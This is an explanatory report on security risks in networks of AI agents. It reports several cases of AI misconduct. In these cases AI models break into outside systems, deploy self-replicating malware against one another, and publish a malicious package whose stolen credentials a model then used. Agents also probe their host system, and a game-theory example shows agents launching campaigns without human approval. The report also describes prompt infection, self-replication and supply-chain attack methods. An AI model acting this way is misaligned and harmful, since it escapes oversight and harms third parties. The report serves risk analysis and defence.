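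In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to test the attack within a team of agents with different jobs. One agent read outside material, and others processed it or used tools. A planted instruction copied itself from agent to agent, so it could reach an agent with access useful to an attacker even if that agent never read anything from outside. It spread even when the agents did not share all their messages. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling each message from another agent, which greatly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards.

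*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated by far the most agents, up to one million, all running a version of LLaVA. The attack was a single picture altered to make the model misbehave. The agents met in random pairs. In each pair, one agent chose a picture from its memory and asked about it, and the other answered and kept the picture. An infected agent asked the question in about half of its pairings, so the number of infected agents could grow by up to half in each round. At that rate, one infected agent would become a million in about 34 rounds. In the simulations, almost all the agents became infected.

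All these models are now obsolete, and some of the results depended on favourable conditions. The *Agent Smith* picture was designed with full access to the model's inner workings, and every agent ran that same model. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds that shared memory in much of the early work stored incoming text and images unchanged. The surrounding software did much of the copying, so the attacker did not have to persuade an agent to do it.

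The success rates cited by Wang and Saxena and the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* and *AgentWorm* indicate that newer models resist planted instructions better, but not well enough to stop them from spreading. The 2024 figures therefore no longer describe current products, though planted instructions can still spread in the same way.

### Ideas that agents pass on

An agent might also spread an idea because other agents have persuaded it to care about that idea. Papadopoulos and Shah, working with researchers at Anthropic, called such ideas mind viruses and tested how well they spread through a team of six agents writing software together. One agent began with hidden instructions that gave it a cause and an urge to promote it, and it could only send messages. The other five had ordinary programming tasks. Each agent had 30 turns.

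The causes were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. Another AI model evolved the starting instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model grade each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. They counted an agent as having adopted a cause only if its file scored 3, which meant that the agent was clearly advocating the idea to its future self.

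The harmless causes spread in all the models, though DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to write the AI welfare cause into its memory. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the team began a project to preserve whale sounds. The AI supremacy cause spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In at least one run, the agents stopped their work and began probing the system they were running on.

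When the infected agent could message only one other agent, which could message the rest, the idea rarely spread past that second agent. Separate tests used a chain of agents that interacted briefly and lost their working memory between interactions, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it into its files. In both settings, agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to infect.

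Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now, because such ideas take effort to construct, often fail on a different model, and are easy to defend against. They expect those defences to come under more strain in larger networks, where more agents give a successful variant more chances to emerge.

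This is good news about persuasion, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every planted instruction. A warning against strange causes may do little to stop an agent from following a line in a shared file that looks like a normal step in its work. The results also suggest that, since harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones, an attacker could spread a harmless idea first and use the network of believers later. The published tests covered the whale and supremacy ideas separately, so it is unclear how well this would work.

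### Influence that a filter would miss

Filters and warnings depend on dangerous text looking suspicious to whatever reads it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that text can influence a model without looking suspicious. They told a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also began to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about birds. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same underlying model.

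*Thought Virus* (2026), by Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, applies a related idea to networks of agents. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, it studies how an infected agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing. A filter that looks for orders, odd requests or forbidden subjects would find nothing in such a conversation. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) claims that small subliminal effects can add up to strong control over a model, which would make a long exchange riskier than a single message.

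A shifted preference gives an attacker less precise control than an instruction. It might make an insurer's agent slightly favor one hospital, but it's hard to see how it could carry a bank account number or a command to send a particular file. The danger is greater when agents make many decisions, because a small bias adds up and no single decision looks wrong. If the effect on conversations also depends on a shared underlying model, a network of different models would be harder to infect. That would be a reason for diversity that the outage figures don't reflect.

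### What has to travel

A malicious instruction may take up only two kilobytes, about a page of text, because the victim supplies the model, but it needs an agent at the other end to read it. A program that carries its own model needs only a computer to run on, but it has to transfer gigabytes. Agents that rely on somebody else's model fall between these extremes.

The essay *personality self replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant whose character and instructions fit in a few text files. Such an agent can replicate by copying those files to another computer, but every copy still needs access to a language model. A related kind of agent steals the keys that customers use to pay for commercial models, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*.

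| What spreads | What it has to copy | Where its model runs | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | About a page of text | The victim's own agent | The victim or the model's provider |
| Agent defined by text files | A few files and free software | A commercial or rented service | The provider of the model |
| Program with its own model | Several gigabytes or more | The computers it has broken into | Each device's owner or internet provider |

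The size of the model limits how easily the last kind can move. A model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Sending it takes half an hour at 20 megabits a second, a fairly ordinary home upload speed. A one-terabyte model would take more than four and a half days. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports experts' objection that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's monitored network would attract attention. This objection is strong for the largest models but much weaker for small ones on unmonitored home networks.

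### Programs that bring a model with them

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models had the skills needed to copy themselves. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks covering how to obtain resources, copy a model's files, install them elsewhere and keep them running. The models managed many of the parts, but none could put them together, and they did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves.

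By May 2026, models in another laboratory could break into a server and install a working model there. Euronews (2026) gives success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. Both installed the files of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, rather than their own. Commercial developers keep the files of their best models on guarded servers, so a commercial model would have to steal its own files to copy itself.

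A prototype worm reported in June, apparently the program that Matsuoka describes, used a freely available model from the start. According to Scientific American, it was an experiment in an isolated virtual environment, and its makers did not disclose which model they used. Ordinary worms typically exploit one or a few weaknesses that their authors chose in advance, but this one could look for a different weakness on each machine. Fixing one weakness would therefore not have stopped it, though fixing every known weakness on the network might have.

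Agents have also used self-copying software on each other without an outside attacker. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic told three agents running the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The agents could not all succeed, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another.

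### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether a program that copies itself could run on cheap household devices, without a data centre that someone could switch off. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account of the study's three main experiments.

In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small free model, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware without help. It succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware, including small developer boards, Mac computers and servers.

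Another experiment connected 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and divided a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, among them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

The remaining experiment tested whether an AI agent could spread across eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The agent had to find the next device, enter it, transfer files, start a model there and repeat the process. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, did this on all eight devices in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. No other freely available model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

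Tom's Hardware explains that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself onto the devices, contrary to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and less capable model, on each device. Shutting down the one server running GLM-5.2 would have ended the spread.

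The break-in was also artificially easy, because the researchers had left a debugging connection open on every device without a password. They did not test the programs against real security measures. The study shows that small models can set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware and that a very large one can manage a chain of installations. The warning about household devices depends on a small model doing both, which the study did not show.

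Anthropic expects that gap to close soon. Based on past improvements in AI capability, it projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. The projection assumes that general ability translates into skill at this task, and a more capable model would not speed up a $55 box. Scripps News reports that in one test, where copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

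Slowness is a serious obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that, at the rate measured on the boxes, installing a working copy of the smaller model would take 28 to 51 hours, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Conventional worms can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, as the real botnet Kimwolf did, would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work.

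An outbreak could take much less time than that total suggests, because every new copy could also spread. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, one would become two million in 21 doublings, or less than four weeks. If it doubled every four days, it would take twelve weeks. Both figures assume that no attempt fails and no owner cleans a device, so the real spread would be slower, but slow copying by each device does not by itself rule out a large outbreak.

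A self-copying AI program would keep spreading only if it copied itself faster than it was removed. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that when internet providers quarantined and notified customers infected by Mirai, an earlier worm for household devices, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. At a steady rate, that means infections halved about every four days with notification and every seven without. A program that would otherwise double every five days would therefore shrink where providers notified their customers but grow where they didn't. An AI program might be harder to remove than Mirai, though, which disappeared when a device restarted.

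Even a huge outbreak would have little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the larger model but would match only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the number in Colossus 1. Hijacked devices can still do great damage without much intelligence. In 2016, attackers used cameras and routers infected with Mirai to overwhelm a company that directs Internet traffic, which cut off users in the United States and Europe from Amazon, PayPal and many other sites, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

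### How outside experts responded

Specialists mostly accepted the experiments but disagreed about their importance. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, and he saw some "vendor exaggeration" in the report. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that improvises ways into devices might have no single point where anyone could stop it.

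Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objected to the word "self-replicating", telling Engadget that dividing one model among many machines is "not full propagation". He expects something closer to a dropper, a small program that gains a foothold and fetches instructions or other software from elsewhere. Such a program would spread faster than one that moves a whole model, but it would depend on the rest of the network to run the model. Bailey also noted that Mirai already ran on many types of hardware, although people had to adapt it to each type. AI could do that work, which would make attacks cheaper.

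Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, would have predicted serious concern from the summer of 2027, about half a year later than Anthropic did. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News that nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public around the same time, so it stood to gain from attention, but that doesn't change what happened on the eight devices.

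People who use AI to write ordinary worms may be the more immediate danger, since an ordinary worm doesn't have to carry a model. In 2025, before the strongest current models came out, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed security experts and forecasters. It asked them to assume that AI made expert-level attack methods widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose to tens of billions of dollars. This was a pilot survey, and the answers depend entirely on the assumption, so they are not a forecast for 2026.

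### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers have demonstrated entry, acceptance and effect in products that people use every day. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security showed that one e-mail could make Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, leak internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. In 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated storage by using planted text to put a lasting instruction into ChatGPT's memory, where it influenced later conversations. OpenAI then closed the route he had used to extract data. These demonstrations show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often criminals exploit such flaws.

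Self-copying text has passed between agents in many experiments, but nobody seems to have publicly documented it spreading among the agents of unrelated customers in ordinary use. This may be partly because few agents yet exchange messages across companies. Poor records may also hide such cases, since an assistant that sends an e-mail because of a planted instruction leaves much the same trace as one doing its job.

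People have already used self-copying programs without AI to hijack millions of household devices. AI models have also gained unauthorised access to computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and broke into three organisations' systems. Those models run in data centres and did not copy their own files onto the systems they entered. A model small enough to spread between computers has so far needed an unsecured target and a much larger model to direct it. Anthropic's October report says that no full rogue replicator exists yet.

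## Stolen credentials and tampered software components

An attacker with a working password can get into a system without fooling a model or building a worm. AI agents are good targets for password thieves because they need access to other systems, such as a diary, a mailbox or a customer database, to be useful. Agents also run on software from many sources, and one tampered component can collect the passwords of everyone who installs it.

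### How authority travels

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program act with someone's authority. When the clinic's manager connects the booking agent to the patient records, she logs in to the records system and approves a list of permissions. The system then issues a token, a long string of characters that the agent sends with each request. OAuth, the usual standard for this, often provides both an access token, which typically expires within hours, and a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain new access tokens, sometimes for months. The manager never shares her password, but anyone who obtains a token can use the access it grants.

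The agent can then pass some of this authority on. To send a car, the transport firm's agent needs one patient's address and appointment time. The booking agent could look these up and send them, or obtain a pass that gives access to only that appointment. The easiest method is to hand over its own token, which gives access to every patient's record. Yang and colleagues point out that the harm an attacker can do depends on the authority available through the agents they can reach, as well as the number of those agents.

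### The confused deputy

Suppose a fraudster books a ride with the transport firm and types into the notes box that the driver must know the diagnoses of everyone else travelling that morning. The firm's agent treats this note as an instruction. It cannot open medical records, so it asks the clinic's booking agent, which has access. The booking agent has dealt with the firm for months and sends the list. The firm's agent then copies it into the fraudster's booking confirmation.

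The programmer Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in the folder that held a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

The clinic's records system checked that the booking agent was allowed to read those records. It needed to check whether the person behind the request was allowed to read them, but the booking agent's request no longer identified that person.

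A thief with a stolen token can use the records system directly. This bypasses a safeguard present in confused deputy attacks, where the attacker has to talk a model into misusing its access and a well-trained model may refuse.

### Why one theft becomes many

A supplier that connects to its customers' systems holds a token for each customer. Suppose a thief copies 1,000 tokens and needs six minutes to empty each customer's database. If the tokens expire after an hour, the thief reaches ten customers. If they work until somebody cancels them, and nobody notices the theft for ten days, the thief reaches all 1,000 customers in just over four days. Expiry helps less if the thief works on twenty databases at once, and it barely helps if the thief also has the refresh tokens and whatever else is needed to use them.

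What a token allows its holder to do matters as much as how long it lasts. A thief can't read a database with a token that only adds new enquiries to it, but a token that can export the whole database may also expose passwords that people have typed into it. The thief can then use those passwords to get into other systems, even after the supplier has cancelled every stolen token.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

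Both weaknesses contributed to a theft in August 2025. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, an online database where companies keep customer records and support requests.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the break-in had begun months earlier, with someone using Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered the computers Drift rented from Amazon. From there, the intruder took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connections. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

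*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted to collect such credentials. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

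Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some of these may have lost nothing. Only 22 companies had confirmed they were affected by the time The Hacker News (2025) reported Mandiant's findings in September, and that count excludes any that had not disclosed an impact. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, says hundreds of organisations were affected.

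Cloudflare had used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. Its logs show that the attacker entered its Salesforce database on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days learning how it was organised and how much data could be retrieved at once. The attacker returned on 16 August to count the support requests. The next day, the attacker exported the text of those requests in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

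On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned it was a victim on 23 August. Google warned the public on 26 August. After finding the e-mail thefts, it advised customers on 28 August to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Google cancelled the e-mail tokens itself. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft's connection to Salesforce resumed on 7 September.

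The cancellation came three days after the attacker exported Cloudflare's data, and it had no effect on credentials inside the stolen text. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put keys in support requests, but some had done so. Its staff also found 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens in the text and replaced them between 26 and 29 August, so the attacker could have used them for nine to twelve days. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone did. Customers who may never have heard of Drift had to check what they had written in their support requests.

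Cloudflare afterwards began replacing the credentials of its connected services every week, and it advises companies to give each outside service only the access it needs. A website's chat box arguably needs to add enquiries to a database but not to export the support requests already there. Cloudflare also recommends accepting a supplier's token only from known network addresses. The attacker worked from rented servers and the anonymity network Tor, so this check could have blocked the stolen tokens unless the attacker sent requests through Drift's own machines.

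Although Drift is an AI product, these accounts contain no evidence that the attacker tried to manipulate its model. The attacker wanted Drift's access, and an older chat program with the same tokens would have been just as useful.

### What an agent loads

An agent's supply chain is everything its makers and operators take from others. Most of it is code libraries, which are ready-made software that developers use instead of writing their own. Libraries install other libraries, so a small agent can contain code from hundreds of strangers. Many of the Python libraries used for AI come from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can publish.

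Model files are a less obvious risk. Some formats can contain commands that run as soon as a computer opens the file, so many developers now prefer formats that store only numbers. Attackers can also hide harmful behaviour in the numbers themselves. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which attackers implanted behaviour that stayed hidden until a particular pattern triggered it. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading the billions of numbers in a model.

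A tool server, such as one that uses MCP, offers an agent functions it can call, each with a description in ordinary language that the model reads before using the tool. The server's owner can change a description long after the clinic approved it. Suppose someone changes the description of the booking agent's address finder so that it asks for the patient's date of birth "to improve matching". The agent would probably start sending it, although no malicious code has run at the clinic. Jing and colleagues add that descriptions can also affect which tool the model chooses, and that a series of calls can be harmful even when each call looks harmless.

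Add-on skills carry the same risk. A skill is typically a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a type of task. A malicious skill may be a page of plausible advice with one harmful step, which an ordinary virus scanner is unlikely to detect.

Security teams already keep lists of the components in their software so that they can look up where a library is running when someone finds a flaw in it. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) recommend such lists for agents too. They note that listing an agent's components is harder than listing those of ordinary software, because the list would have to record the versions of the model, its memory and its training data as well as the code.

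### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. A clinic that keeps a second AI provider as a fallback might well use it, and its program would then hold the API keys for both.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. The attackers used LiteLLM's publishing token, which had leaked through Trivy, the project's security scanner. Akamai (2026) traces the attack back to a token that a group called TeamPCP stole from Trivy's GitHub project through a badly configured workflow. That token still worked three weeks later. The attackers also tampered with the library of Telnyx, a communications company.

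Sources disagree about how many times the files were downloaded and how long they were available. PyPI counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) links to an early count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the files were available. PyPI's later figure is probably better, since PyPI runs the registry.

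Download counts don't measure the number of victims, however. Automated systems often reinstall the same library many times a day, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version instead of pinning the library, which means naming the exact version to install. Willison's post also cites a count of 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, of which 88%, or about 2,050, had not pinned it in a way that excluded the bad versions. Users of those packages could have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM themselves.

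One named victim is Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. According to Tom's Hardware, it faces several class action lawsuits over personal information, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company. Information from the Mercor break-in later helped a group guess the online location of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and use it without permission. If that account is right, a weakness in a security scanner's GitHub project contributed to the unauthorised use of Mythos, through a library and then Mercor.

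PyPI describes the general pattern as a cycle in which attackers use credentials stolen from developers' computers to tamper with more libraries. The reproduction number, R, applies here too. To take an invented rate, if one download in 100,000 gave the attackers a working key to another library as popular as LiteLLM, 119,000 downloads would yield an R of about 1.2. Blocking the files in half the time would reduce it to 0.6. This is why an hour's delay in blocking files matters for a library with 15 to 20 million installations a week.

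One easy precaution, which PyPI recommends, is to set installation tools to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both bad versions of LiteLLM. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because the delay would hold them back too. Early users also help detect malware. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM's malware to PyPI, the first of them 79 minutes after it appeared. If everybody waited three days, detection would depend more heavily on the researchers who scan new files.

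LiteLLM and Telnyx have since replaced their long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. LiteLLM also rebuilt its release process with separate environments and stricter checks, and released a clean version on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026). But Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), who run LiteLLM, reported that attackers compromised the release process again on 21 October and published another version that stole credentials. They say the attacker had to defeat several independent controls this time. That would mean the new process made an attack harder, though LiteLLM has a strong interest in saying so.

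### A package published by a model

In another PyPI incident, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the AI model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a security test, and the package ran on 15 outside systems. In the test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test.

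In the test environment, the model found instructions for the imaginary company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It reasoned that the company's computers would install a package it published under that name. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an e-mail address, and getting an address seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free e-mail provider that PyPI had not blocked.

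The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into one of the company's databases. Fifteen systems is far fewer than LiteLLM's downloads, mostly because the package was new and hardly anyone had a reason to install it.

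Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, which had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. The model had seen considerable evidence that it was on the real internet and tended to explain it away. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with stronger evidence, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates may not predict what a model would do on the real internet, because a model that calls a simulated test a simulation is correct.

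The security firm Sophos considers it new that the model came up with the supply-chain attack by itself. Human attackers have for years published packages under names they expect other people's software to request, and they would have known that uploading one was a crime.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Most losses probably still come from ordinary weaknesses. The Drift theft started with a break-in at a GitHub account, and the LiteLLM compromise started with a badly configured workflow and a token that lasted too long. Even the Claude models that broke into three organisations during tests mainly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic says they neither found nor exploited any complex flaw. Nichols and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 IT companies in which only 18% had fully adopted "zero trust", the practice of checking every request, including those from inside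 the company's own network. A clinic with a limited budget would probably do better to cancel old tokens and pin its library versions than to buy a product marketed as detecting misled agents.

Nichols and colleagues agree that agents need ordinary precautions, but they expect agents to undermine some of the assumptions behind those precautions. Many controls rely on a person noticing something odd, or on each user's behaviour staying much the same from month to month. An agent may work without anyone watching, and its behaviour can change from one task to the next. Its account of what it did may also be wrong. An agent can also be misled just by reading a tool's description, a risk with little equivalent in ordinary software.

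No published count of losses seems to show how much each kind of weakness contributes. Such a count could easily overstate the share caused by stolen credentials, because investigators can recognise a stolen token by its logins from strange addresses, whereas a misled agent's logs look much like those of an agent doing its job.

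## Failures that arise when no part has been attacked

A network can also do harm when nobody has stolen a credential or planted an instruction and every agent would pass a safety test, because a group does not necessarily have the properties that all its members share.

Suppose a hospital has five purchasing agents and a budget of $6,000 a day. Each agent may spend up to $2,000, and on a busy Monday each spends $1,500. No agent exceeds its own limit or the hospital's budget, so each agent's record would look normal, but together they spend $7,500.

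Some properties of individual agents do carry over to the group. If none of the five agents can delete a patient's record, and none can acquire that power, the group can't delete one either. Spending limits don't carry over, because the amounts add up. Limits on disclosure can fail in a similar way. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can each respect their own limits on what they reveal while their combined outputs reconstruct protected information. For example, one agent might confirm that a patient has a 9 a.m. appointment, and another that the 9 a.m. clinic treats HIV.

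### Agents that would wait if they were alone

The hospital can fix its budget problem by checking the total before each purchase. It is harder to fix a group of agents that accept human control when alone but not when together. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why an agent might choose to be corrigible. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of gaining 10 points and a 30% chance of losing 10. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. Waiting is worth 7 if the person knows which case applies, and so allows the good action and blocks the bad one. An agent that is unsure and expects the person to know better therefore does best by waiting.

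People make mistakes, which lowers the value of asking them. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how unsure an agent must be for waiting to remain worthwhile. Suppose its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent prefers to wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

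If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if it expects a higher value, and switches itself off if it expects a lower one.

In the paper's main example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, here called A and B, that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40% of the budget and B's gets 60%. Each agent would wait if the other were switched off, because it values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. With both switched on, they expect these results:

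| What the agents do | Value A expects | Value B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait for the manager | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| A launches, B waits | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| A waits, B launches | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| Both launch | −0.10 | 0.10 |

If both agents plan to wait, A gains by launching, because 0.41 is more than 0.39. Once A launches, B also gains by launching, because 0.10 is more than 0.03. Neither agent then gains by switching back to waiting. The manager has lost control of both campaigns, and both agents expect a worse result than if both had waited. They launch because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money.

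The margins in this example are thin, and both agents start close to the limit of 0.5. The example proves that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the failure under many other rules for combining the two results, but they left the supporting plots for a longer version of the paper.

The problem provably disappears when the values of the actions simply add up. The group is then corrigible exactly when every agent is. A small bonus for acting together is enough to break this rule. For example, an agent that values its campaign at 0.4 would wait. But if running both campaigns earns an extra 0.15, its launch is worth 0.55 once the other agent has launched, so the agent launches without asking.

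Expectations can matter as much as the payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. Each country scores 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its country scores 4 and the other scores 2. A system does best by waiting if it expects the other to wait, but by acting if it estimates the chance of the other acting at more than two-thirds. Mistrust alone can therefore lead both systems to act without human approval.

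These results cover two agents that choose at the same time without communicating. Communication might help agents agree to wait, or help one mislead the other. Language models don't choose by calculating expected values in this way, so the mathematics can't predict how a commercial product will behave. It does show that a group can fail to be corrigible even when each member is.

### Errors passed down a chain

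A group of agents can fail because its members trust what they receive. Suppose six agents work in sequence, each handles its step correctly 97% of the time, and no later agent corrects a mistake. The chain gets 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of its tasks right, which is below 95% even though every agent is above it.

Agents could catch one another's mistakes, but they may agree too easily. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Their agreement then looks like confirmation to anyone reading the final answer.

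*More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* summarises a study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, of how real teams of agents fail. The researchers gave programming and mathematics problems to teams of GPT-4o agents running on several open-source frameworks. Annotators sorted the failures in more than 150 unsuccessful attempts into 14 types. Five types concerned poor specifications, such as an agent losing track of its role. Six were breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification, as the insurer's agent did when it guessed what 06/05 meant. The other three were failures of checking, such as stopping before confirming that the task was done.

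The researchers then tried to repair two of the frameworks. AG2's failure rate on mathematics problems fell from 15.7% to 11% with better instructions and to 11.2% with reorganised roles. ChatDev's failure rate on programming problems fell from 10.4% to 9.7% with better instructions and to 8.5% with reorganised roles. ChatDev's test has only 164 problems, so even the larger improvement amounts to about three problems and could be due to chance.

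Sorting failed attempts shows how teams fail, but not whether a single agent would have done better on the same problems. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes at each step. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, a six-step chain succeeds 97% of the time. But people tend to give better agents longer jobs, and a forty-step chain with the same success rate per step succeeds only 82% of the time.

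### Markets that react to their own prices

An error in a chain travels one way, but in a market each program's trades change the prices that all the programs read next. A program can therefore react to the effects of its own behaviour.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Wang and Saxena put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. US regulators concluded that an investment firm had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program set its pace by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that day, but this feedback didn't depend on anyone breaking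 into a trading program.

A false message can set off the same kind of reaction. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Large US companies lost about $136 billion in market value within minutes and regained it almost as fast once the agency denied the story. The trading programs that sold on the false report had not been attacked and were working as designed.

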